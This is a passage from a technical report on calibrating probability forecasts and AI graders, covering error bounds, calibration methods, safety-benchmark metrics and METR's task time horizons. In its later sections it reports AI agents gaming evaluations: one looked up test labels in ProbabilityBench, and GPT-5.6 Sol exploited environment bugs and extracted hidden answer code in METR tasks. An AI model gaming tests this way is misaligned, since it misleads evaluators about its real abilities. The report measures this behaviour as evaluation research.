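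The weighting causes a similar difficulty at the top of the scale. If an interval contains a share q of all answers, the average error of the forecasts within it is at most Δ/q, where Δ is the cutoff error. A cutoff error of 0.05 limits the average error to 25 percentage points for the top fifth of answers. For the top twentieth, the bound is 1, which is no limit because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may care about an even smaller share of answers.

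### How many labels the cutoff error needs

Proposition 4.1 of Rossellini and colleagues states that for a fixed predictor and any distribution, the estimated and true cutoff errors differ by at most

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence the numerator is 22.4. The margin is then 0.71 for 1,000 labels and 0.22 for 10,000, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 labels.

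Typical errors are far smaller. With 1,000 labels and a perfectly calibrated predictor whose values are evenly spread, the estimate averages about 0.02. The constant 20 comes from a general argument that covers every distribution, and a sharper proof might well lower it.

An evaluator who only wants to test for perfect calibration doesn't need the constant. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, each label is a coin flip with the stated probability. The evaluator can simulate thousands of sets of labels from the stated probabilities and see how often the simulated cutoff error is as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the evaluator can reject perfect calibration at the 5% level, for any distribution and sample size. But failing to reject it does not show that the predictor is calibrated, and Ciosek and colleagues point out that tests of this kind are not designed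 to measure how far a predictor is from calibrated.

The evaluator can also use the margin to get a continuous curve with a guarantee. The evaluator fits any curve, for example by Platt scaling, on half of the labels and estimates its cutoff error on the other half. If the estimate plus the margin is at most a chosen limit c, the evaluator uses the curve, and otherwise states the overall rate for every answer. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for all but very small samples, the result has a cutoff error of at most c with probability at least 1 − 2δ under every distribution. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, however, the margin for the 500 test labels is 1.004, so the method always uses the overall rate. For c = 0.1, a curve can pass only with about 100,000 labels or more.

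### Isotonic regression has a bound and Platt scaling does not

Each step of an isotonic fit equals the observed rate in its group, so on the labelled answers the running total returns to zero at the end of every step, and the estimated cutoff error is exactly zero. The true error on new answers can then come only from sampling. Rossellini and colleagues show that it is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

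with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for every distribution, even if the true frequency does not rise with the score. The table gives both results at 95% confidence.

| Labels | Margin for the estimated cutoff error of a fixed predictor | Limit on the cutoff error of isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | none (the formula gives 1.12) |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
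| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With few labels, histogram binning gives a much better guarantee than isotonic regression. With five equal-count bins and 1,000 labels, Gupta and Ramdas's margin at 95% confidence is 0.115 for all stated values simultaneously, so the ECE and the cutoff error are both at most 0.115. Isotonic regression needs about 94,000 labels to guarantee the same limit, and its guarantee covers only the cutoff error.

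No such bound holds for Platt scaling. In Rossellini and colleagues' counterexample, which has four equally common scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), the dCE of the fitted curve and the other two measures stay above zero however much data there is. The similar invented case from earlier shows how large the error can be. Fitting a logistic curve makes the average stated probability match the overall rate, so the errors cancel over the whole scale but not over each part of it. At the second score, which a quarter of the answers receive, the curve gives 26.5% instead of 10%. This is a cutoff error of 0.04 that more data can't remove.

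Many evaluators would accept this modest error, but it can't be bounded in advance because it depends on how far the true curve is from a logistic one. Rossellini and colleagues also describe a modified form of Platt scaling with the same kind of guarantee as isotonic regression.

### Assuming that the true frequency doesn't swing too much

Evaluators who want to bound the ECE itself have to rule out the striped world. Ciosek and colleagues do this by assuming that the total variation of the true frequency curve, the total amount it rises and falls along the score scale, is at most a known number V. If the frequency never falls as the score rises, V = 1 is enough, because the curve can rise at most from 0 to 1.

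The method divides the labels into two parts. It fits a step function to the first part by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the jumps. It then averages the distance between the stated probability and the step function over the second part. The upper limit on the ECE is this average plus allowances for the error of the step function and for sampling.

The allowances are large. With V = 1, an even split and a fitted curve that also varies by 1, they add up to about 0.80 at 95% confidence for 1,000 labels, 0.19 for 100,000 and 0.06 for ten million. With 1,000 labels, the crude limit E|Y − f(X)| is usually better and needs no assumption. The allowances shrink only at a rate of n^(−1/4), because a curve with limited total variation can still have one steep jump anywhere on the scale.

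Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify bounded variation from a finite sample, even one without noise. They defend the assumption by arguing that a classifier trained to separate positive from negative examples should give higher scores to examples that are more likely to be positive. This argument is weaker for a language model that grades answers against written criteria, because it was not trained on the panel's verdicts. If it gives credit for completeness, a long and detailed answer with a fatal error may score higher than a short correct one, and the frequency of positives could fall near the top of the scale. A few such reversals do little harm if they raise V from 1 to only 2 or 3, because the largest allowance grows with the square root of V.

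As with smoothness, the assumption is false if the panel is consistent and every text has its own score, because no reasonable V would be large enough. The evaluator again has to treat the fine digits of the score as noise.

An outside auditor can at least refute the monotone version, although no data can confirm that the frequency never falls as the score rises. If 50 of 200 answers in one bin are useful and only 10 of 200 in the next bin up, the exact ranges described earlier are 18–33% and 2–10%. These don't overlap, so the frequency must fall somewhere.

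### Confidence intervals that hold in large samples

With stronger assumptions, 1,000 labels can be enough for a useful interval. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) study the average squared gap between stated probability and true frequency in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. The square root of this average is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, so an upper limit on the root is also an upper limit on the ECE.

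Sun and colleagues first remove the upward bias of the binned estimate. If ten answers in a bin have a stated probability of 30%, and that probability is correct, the squared gap between 30% and the observed rate still averages 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021. To remove this bias, they multiply the errors (outcome minus stated probability) of two different answers and average the products over all pairs in the bin. The errors of different answers are independent, so their product averages the square of the true gap, which is zero here.

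The resulting estimate's chance variation shrinks like 1/√n if the predictor is miscalibrated and faster if it is calibrated. The estimate can also be negative, although the true value cannot. The accompanying confidence interval allows for both, and includes zero only when the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. If every stated probability is ten points too low and 1,000 scores are spread evenly, the interval for the ECE runs from roughly 7 to 12 points.

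The coverage of these intervals approaches the chosen level as the sample size n grows, under three conditions. First, the gap between probability and frequency must be smooth, meaning that its values at any two scores differ by at most a constant times the distance between the scores raised to the power s, for some s between 0 and 1. Second, the scores must cover the whole scale, and the number of labels in every bin must keep growing. Third, the number of bins must grow faster than n^(1/(4s)). For yes-or-no outcomes, it must also grow more slowly than n, which is possible only if s is greater than ¼.

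Anyone with the grader's scores can check, without labels, whether the scores cover the scale. A grader that uses only a few values, like Landesberg's, fails this check. In a dangerous-capability test, most answers may score near zero, which would leave the upper bins almost empty. For continuous scores, smoothness is as hard to verify as bounded variation, and the right number of bins depends on s, which the evaluator does not know.

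Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval includes zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. That is true, but a small test set widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero, so providers would gain by collecting fewer labels. The upper end of the interval is a better figure to ask for.

### Adding noise to the scores

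The second method of Ciosek and colleagues smooths the curve instead of assuming it is smooth. The evaluator replaces each score with a random number near it, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with width h and confined to the range from 0 to 1. Answers from a neighbourhood of scores can now receive the same published score, so the true frequency at that score is an average over the neighbourhood, which removes the stripes of the striped world. The slope of the new curve is at most 1/(2h), whatever the original curve looked like. With h = 1/64, the slope is at most 32, so the score must rise by at least 0.03 for the frequency to climb from 0% to 100%.

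This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern scores that are fixed functions of the item. In the proofs, sampling from a long list ties each score to a single label. With fresh noise, an entry gets a different score each time, and other entries can produce the same scores. The evaluator has to draw new noise for every published score. If the noise is derived from the text, the same answer always gets the same noise, so the score is again a fixed function and the guarantee no longer holds.

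Because the slope has a known limit, the evaluator can estimate the frequency at a score from the labels of nearby answers and calculate how far off the estimate could be. The limit on the ECE is the average distance between the scores and the estimated frequencies, plus allowances for smoothing and sampling. Ciosek and colleagues report that it takes about ten million labels to bound the ECE to within 0.01 or 0.02. If 500 of an evaluator's 1,000 labels are used to estimate the frequencies, the smoothing allowance alone is about 0.33 for evenly spread scores, so this limit is again no better than the crude one.

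For a grader's score, this is the easiest of the assumptions to defend, because the evaluator makes it true by adding the noise. An auditor can confirm it by reading the code, without any labels. The certificate applies only to the noisy scores, so the evaluator has to publish those. With h = 1/64, a score in the middle of the scale moves by about 1.8 points on average. Ciosek and colleagues found that this hardly affected how well three classifiers ranked their items. But an answer just below a threshold may land above it, and the same answer may get 28% one day and 32% the next.

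The noise distorts scores for rare outcomes most. A score near zero has almost no room to fall, so the noise mostly raises it, and an original score of 0.002 becomes about 0.02 on average. Cutting the noise to a tenth would reduce this distortion, but it would also make the slope limit ten times higher, and the evaluator would need about ten times as many labels for the same margin.

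## Experiments comparing calibration methods

The impossibility proofs use distributions that an evaluator may never encounter, so experiments on actual data give a better idea of how large calibration errors usually are. But nobody knows the true frequencies in such data, so experimenters have to estimate the errors from labels. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the frequencies.

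### How real errors compare with the bounds

In 2021 Gupta and Ramdas tested binning methods on 30,000 credit records, where the outcome was default. They fitted a logistic regression to 10,000 records and Platt-scaled it on another 5,000. They drew a calibration set and a test set of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000, and repeated the draw 100 times. Histogram binning used ten bins.

They summarised the results in validity plots, which show, for each margin ε, the share of test items whose stated probability is within ε of the observed rate among items with that stated probability. In one of their plots, ten equally large bins have errors between 0.0015 and 0.071. The curve reaches 90% at a margin of about 0.04, and the ECE is roughly 0.023. A tenth of the items are off by about 0.07, which the ECE alone would not show.

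On the credit data, histogram binning with sample splitting achieved a margin of 0.1 for 90% of items with 1,000 labels, although the theory requires 17,500. Without splitting, 500 labels were enough, compared with 1,500 in theory. With 1,000 labels, the unsplit version met a stricter margin of 0.05 for about 79% of items, and the split version met it for 63%.

With 7,000 labels, the theoretical curve for the unsplit version crossed the measured one, which should be impossible. The cause is noise in the test set. A 20% rate measured on 500 test records per bin has a standard error of 1.8 points, more than the 1.5 points for a rate learned from 700 calibration records. The test set was therefore too small to measure errors as small as the method's.

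Isotonic regression and fixed-width bins did well on the share of items within the margin but badly on the worst stated probability, because some of their groups contained few labels. Scaling-binning assigns each bin its average Platt-scaled probability instead of its observed rate, so it keeps any error in the shape of the Platt curve. It was nearly the best method with 1,000 labels, but histogram binning beat it with 7,000. When labels are scarce, a slightly wrong curve can be more accurate than a noisy observed rate. The Platt curve was fitted to 5,000 other records, while each observed rate came from only about 100.

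Ciosek and colleagues compared their certified upper limits on the ECE with the usual binned estimate on four artificial frequency curves, repeating each experiment 64 times. The binned estimate was very accurate on three curves. On the fourth, its error stayed large however much data they added, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled within bins. The upper limits approached the true ECE on all four curves.

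The limits improved slowly, though. For the method that adds noise to the scores, the gap to the true ECE shrank in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.41 and −0.21, depending on the curve. Halving the gap therefore takes about 5 to 26 times as many labels. This method also gave the lowest upper limits on four real datasets (two of product and business reviews, one of online comments and one of phishing attempts). The true ECE is unknown for these datasets, so the experiment cannot show how far above it the limits are.

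The added noise hardly affected how the three classifiers ranked film reviews, spam and images, but Ciosek and colleagues had trained them with a loss adjusted for the noise. An evaluator who rents a commercial grader can't retrain it, so the noise could degrade its ranking more. The certificate does not depend on retraining.

### A fitted curve with the wrong shape

Rossellini and colleagues simulated forecasts that a logistic curve fits more or less badly. In each of 100 runs they drew 500 scores X evenly from 0 to 1 and set the true frequency to

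α(1 − 2X)² + (1 − α)X,

with a new random α between 0 and 1 for every run. At α = 0 the frequency rises steadily with the score. At α = 1 it is high at both ends and zero in the middle, which no logistic curve can match. They fitted a logistic regression and acted on every item with a forecast of at least 0.35, the best cutoff for calibrated forecasts when a false alarm costs 0.35 and a miss costs 0.65.

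Runs with a small ECE or cutoff calibration error also had small avoidable losses. Distance from calibration was a less reliable guide to avoidable loss, as the case α = 1 shows. A logistic fit to 500 such items is almost flat at 33%, with a slight tilt due to chance. Forecasting exactly 33% for every item would be perfectly calibrated, and the fit is close to that, so its distance from calibration is only about 0.02. But the tilt gives every item a different forecast, which raises the ECE to about 0.26. The cutoff calibration error is also high, at about 0.13.

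If all the forecasts fall below 0.35, nobody acts, and the average loss is 0.217. Acting at only one end of the scale would lower the loss to 0.156, and acting at both ends would lower it to 0.095. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a grader that gives high marks both to useful answers and to long, confident, useless ones.

Rossellini and colleagues calculated all three measures from the true frequencies. The simulation therefore shows which measures would help a decision-maker who knew their true values, but not how accurately those values could be estimated from 500 labels. It also covers only one family of curves and one cutoff.

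### Twenty-one classifiers and five methods

In a much broader comparison, Manokhin and Grønhaug trained 21 classifiers, from logistic regression to pretrained neural networks, on the two-outcome tasks in TabArena, a curated collection of tabular datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn for testing. They fit five calibration methods on a set-aside part of the training data and measured the change in log loss on the held-out fifth.

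Venn–Abers prediction, with its two probabilities merged into one, reduced log loss by 14.2% on average. Beta calibration reduced it by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression increased it slightly, and the fifth method, Pearsonify, increased it markedly. So beta calibration, which is a continuous method, did almost as well as Venn–Abers prediction. Neither beta calibration nor the merged Venn–Abers probability has a distribution-free guarantee. Histogram binning has one, but it was not in the comparison.

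Results varied widely around the averages. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67.1% of cases, Venn–Abers in 63.2% and Platt scaling in 49.8%. Platt scaling was about as likely to raise log loss as to lower it, but the reductions were larger than the increases. Venn–Abers had fewer extreme failures than beta calibration.

Results also depend on the measure. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, by 3.7% but raised log loss. This is probably because it sometimes forecasts 0% or 100%. When such a forecast is wrong, log loss has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for one item cannot exceed 1. On a measure related to ECE, the best of the 21 uncalibrated classifiers was the uninformative one that always predicted the overall rate.

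Calibration tended to harm classifiers that were already good. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICL, a pretrained network for tables, both had better log loss without any of the methods. Linear discriminant analysis, a much older technique, usually improved. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that the calibrated versions were trained on less data, because some was set aside for calibration, which may explain part of the harm. Calibrating a finished grader doesn't reduce its training data, since the expert labels would not otherwise have been used to train it, so the harm could be smaller for graders than for these classifiers.

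### What an average over datasets hides

A method that improves forecasts in two thirds of cases makes them worse in the remaining third, and an evaluator cannot tell from the average which group a new test belongs to. The average also combines classifiers that respond in opposite ways, such as CatBoost and linear discriminant analysis, so it is of little use to someone whose grader behaves like CatBoost.

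The number of cases overstates the evidence because a property of one dataset can affect every case that uses it. TabArena has 38 classification tasks, only some of which have two outcomes. Even if all 38 were used, the 21 classifiers and five folds would produce 3,990 cases, with 105 from each dataset. Suppose a method worked on all 38 datasets, and the datasets were independent draws from the population that contains the evaluator's own test. At 95% confidence, the method could still fail on up to 7.6% of that population, since 0.924³⁸ is about 0.05.

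The datasets are also not draws from that population. TabArena's curators filtered 1,053 datasets for independent rows, at least 500 samples and a genuine tabular prediction task, among other criteria. A dangerous-capability test with twenty rewordings of each question would fail the independence requirement. Manokhin and Grønhaug left out changes in the population, so their comparison provides no evidence about how well a method that learns from test questions works on attackers' requests.

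### Language models that predict their own accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested how well language models can predict their chance of answering a question correctly. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so the target's standard error is at most five percentage points. They use the term "capability calibration" for agreement with this target. It is stricter than calibration as defined earlier, because a model that predicts its average accuracy for every question is calibrated but misses the target on most of them.

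Scoring a forecast against a single answer mixes the forecast's error with the randomness of the answer. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 against single answers and zero against the expected accuracy. Sampling many answers to the same question and scoring the forecast against the fraction that are correct removes almost all of the error due to randomness.

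The experiment covered three fairly small open-weight models and seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. The main baseline was a random number between 0 and 1. Beating this baseline proves little, because always answering 50% gives an expected squared error exactly 1/12 lower than the baseline's. The table compares a constant 50% with the probabilities that Qwen3-8B stated in words, before and after isotonic regression on training questions.

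| Dataset | Always 50% | Stated by Qwen3-8B | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| MMLU (general exams) | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.128 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.197 | 0.409 | 0.133 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.228 | 0.467 | 0.027 |

On the three hardest datasets in the table, the model's estimates were about twice as bad as always stating 50%. Across all three models, stated probabilities were worse than a constant 50% in 8 of 21 model-dataset combinations. None of the eight involved gpt-oss-20b, whose stated probabilities were good on every dataset. Evidently, one model's performance on this task can't be inferred from another's.

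Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression both to the stated probabilities and to the probability that a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer a question. It lowered the error in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated probabilities on a mathematics test, where the error was already only 0.019. A lower error doesn't always mean that the forecasts became informative. If a model is nearly always wrong on SimpleQA, it can get a low error by giving every question a low probability.

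A linear probe was the best low-compute method for two of the three models. It is a simple formula that predicts accuracy from the model's internal activations after the model processes the question. The probe also predicted Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 64 tries with a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.154 for a prediction based on knowing whether one sampled answer was right. But outside evaluators often lack the access to activations that a probe requires.

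### Items with known probabilities

Repeated sampling can't measure the probability of most events in the world, because they happen only once. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three artificial worlds in which the probability of every outcome can be calculated. A model reads a short memo about a scientific paper, a company or a report written by an AI worker, then estimates the chance that reviewers accept the paper, that the company defaults, or that the worker hid a secret in the report's file name.

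The secret is one of 26 letters. A worker who leaks it writes it at a fixed position in a random 16-letter identifier, and half of all workers do so. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. A leaking worker always produces such a match, and an honest one does so by accident 8 times in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 ≈ 76.5%.

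With ordinary data, an experimenter would see only whether this worker leaked the secret, and would have to group many similar items to judge whether a forecast of 76% was more accurate than one of 50%. Here the experimenter knows which world produced the data, and so knows the error of each forecast without binning, even if no two forecasts are the same. This also prevents a striped world from being mistaken for a smooth one.

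Dai and colleagues measured the error by KL divergence, the expected increase in log loss compared with stating the true probability. When the true probability is 76.5%, a forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.15, and an overconfident forecast of 95% has a divergence of 0.20. They gave 16 models 25 labelled examples each and tested them on 900 cases in each of three worlds. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest error in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two.

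More examples did not always help. In a separate test with 1,500 cases per world, going from no examples to 50 in the peer-review world lowered the error of Jev, the decision model from the crash-report study, from 0.248 to 0.203. The error of GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Stating the published acceptance rate of 24.1% for every paper would give an error of about 0.36, calculated from that rate and the published remaining uncertainty. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than this uninformative forecast, although results varied considerably between runs. Both models improved in the credit-risk world.

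The benchmark can also be used to check the calibration measures. Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error, the largest weighted gap between forecasts and outcomes over many subgroups and probability bins. The estimate was positive even for the true probabilities at every sample size they tried, because the largest of several hundred noisy gaps is almost never zero. A positive estimate on real data is therefore not enough to show that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

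Cheating is also easier to detect when the true probabilities are known. In some trials, an AI agent had access to the test labels while it wrote a prediction program. One such program looked up the answers and was right about all 500 companies. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would achieve. With real data, where the true probabilities are unknown, the program's perfect score might have been mistaken for skill.

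### From simulated memos to dangerous capabilities

The probabilities in these worlds are exact because the researchers wrote the rules. The memos use fixed phrases, and eight three-level factors describe each paper or company. One agent worked out the letter rule from 50 memos and matched the best possible predictor on all 500 test cases. This result provides little evidence that the same agent can judge whether a chemistry protocol would work, since nobody has a formula for that probability.

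Dai and colleagues show that a few expert verdicts per answer are not enough to approximate the answer's true probability. If every answer had a true probability of 50% and two experts judged each one independently, a quarter of the answers would get two "no" verdicts and another quarter two "yes" verdicts, so the data would appear to contain clearly useless and clearly useful answers when there were none. More experts reduce this error, but they may share a mistaken belief about what works, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

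Safety filters can bias the sample used for calibration, a problem most forecasting tasks don't have. Dai and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.8 Flash from the file-name world because 16 of its replies were filtered, although the memos contain nothing dangerous. Filters would probably block far more requests to grade answers about weapons. If they mostly block the most harmful answers, a grader calibrated on the rest may be badly miscalibrated on the answers it never scored.

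## What published safety and capability evaluations report

Published evaluations rarely assign a probability to each answer. Most give one number for a whole test, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused, and readers have to decide what that number implies about use outside the test.

### Pass rates and probabilities

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of them fixed lists of prompts with a scoring rule. They coded each one by hand for which risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its measurements to the world. They judged quantification against probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering practice that describes a risk by the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences.

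For 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is the rate of a binary outcome, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Yu and colleagues object that benchmarks treat these rates as calibrated probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

The 79% is the share of benchmarks that rely on proportions. Using a proportion is harmless if nobody claims it is anything more, so the figure doesn't show how common that mistake is. Yu and colleagues cite two examples of benchmarks actually calling these frequencies "probabilities". They also caution that their exact counts, which come from manual coding, indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

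A pass rate can serve as a probability. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a population and a model answers 40 of them harmfully. Assigning every new prompt a 4% probability of a harmful answer is histogram binning with a single bin, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.9% to 5.4%. The interval is valid for any distribution of prompts, as long as the new prompts come from the same population.

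Benchmark prompts rarely come from a population in this sense, because designers write or select them to provoke failures. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use predefined, fixed data, and 143 test only single exchanges, although a real user can follow up or rephrase. At best, an interval around such a benchmark's failure rate describes the rate on other prompts that the same designers might have written. Yu and colleagues found that 198 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Designers who try to reduce it mostly work on agreement between graders, which doesn't make the prompts more like real requests.

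### Weighting failure rates by real use

Yu and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the failure rate in each category of harm by the category's share of real queries:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Its refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations. Two of the four printed results don't follow from the formula. The table gives prevalences and results per million queries.

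| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,010 |

The printed result for violence can't be right, because it implies that the model answered 11,500 of 7,900 violent queries. Swapping the prevalences of the last two categories reproduces both printed results, so Yu and colleagues probably mixed up the two rows. If the printed prevalences are correct, sexual content is the largest source of exposure, about six times as large as violence, whereas the printed results make violence almost ten times as large as sexual content. Either way, categories with similar refusal rates differ in exposure by a factor of several hundred.

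A "calibrated frequency" estimates how often a query belongs to a category and the model doesn't refuse it. The formula involves no comparison with outcomes, so the result isn't calibrated in the sense used so far. The weighting adjusts only the mix of categories, which makes it a coarse version of the earlier correction for covariate shift. The estimate therefore requires the model to refuse real queries in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. If real queries about violence are mostly about films and history, the model will refuse them less often than the benchmark's prompts, and most of its answers will be harmless.

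A longer chain of factors makes the result depend even less on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply the benchmark failure rate (0.6%) by the share of relevant adversarial queries (1%), the share of failures that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $13,600, which they round to $10,000. Their high-severity assumption of $2.9 million in damages raises the product to about $1.25 million, while doubling the benchmark's failure rate would only double it. They present the figure as an order-of-magnitude illustration, not a prediction.

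They apply the same approach to chatbots that US teenagers ask about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol has 14 times the potential-harm burden of Claude Sonnet 5, although both fall below an acceptable standard in 12.5% of cases. The difference comes from popularity, since they assume a platform share of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. The burden per conversation is lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.34) than for Claude Sonnet 5 (about 0.52). The total burden is useful for deciding where improvement would reach the most teenagers, but a teenager choosing between the two would need the per-conversation figure. Both figures depend on a language model's grades, which matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. If that means 23 of 30, the exact 95% interval for the agreement rate is 58% to 90%.

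### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that involves a fitted probability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. To measure the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates.

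In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Written without logarithms, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each model, using about 230 tasks and typically eight attempts at each. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate.

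For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h is about 12 hours. The task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 70% on a three-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

This is the curve used in Platt scaling, with the logarithm of human time in place of a grader's score. Because task length varies continuously, nobody could give these probabilities a distribution-free calibration guarantee, and METR claims none. It publishes confidence intervals, which it computes by resampling task families, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. This accounts for similarity between tasks in a family, which a formula for independent items would ignore. But the intervals measure uncertainty about h assuming the logistic curve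 is correct, and don't measure how well the curve fits at any particular task length.

Like the 30% for answer 1,001, the 50% in a time horizon is an average over a group, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

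### The March revision

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on β², which it later described as a mistake. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks for strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The March post then tries other reasonable choices, and one experiment shows how the logistic shape can distort the result. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. The fit maximises likelihood, so a failure adds 6.9 units of log loss if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, compared with 2.3 units if it was 90%. These penalties make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50%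 time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

The table below gives the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 under several of METR's alternatives. The common-slope figure is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted value and reported percentage change.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 12 h |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
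| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The correction for errors in human times matters because those times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. An unusually long recorded time is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, so strong models are credited with completing longer tasks than they really did. METR regards its correction as very uncertain because the method adds artificial noise to the data and extrapolates backwards to estimate the result without noise.

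The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out the five public tasks that METR's suite takes from RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark. Opus 4.6 did very well on those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6 that would be a range of roughly 6 to 24 hours, which includes every value in the table except the last. But all the alternative estimates are lower than the standard one, and several are lower because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. When METR announced the current suite in January 2026, it counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them (METR,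 2026).

When METR predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit, the version with a common slope did best. This is evidence for choosing that version, but only for tasks like those in the suite.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A curve also needs a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

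| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The same attempts can produce very different results depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with two honest successes, four honest failures and four cheating attempts. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 33% if they are left out and 60% if they count as successes. The task is then beyond the model's 50% level under the first two rules and within it under the third. Because the suite has few long tasks, scoring a handful of them differently can move the curve a great deal.

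For GPT-5.6 Sol, the definition of success affects the estimate more than sampling error does. Going from the first rule to the last multiplies the estimate by at least 24, while the upper end of the first interval is only 3.5 times the first estimate. The second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, and it calls none of the three estimates robust.

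None of the rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable lower estimate of a model's ability to do the work as specified, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed without it. Leaving those attempts out is accurate only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved honestly, which seems unlikely if it cheats when it gets stuck. Counting them as successes exaggerates the model's engineering ability, but someone worried about a model that evades restrictions would want to know about every exploit that worked.

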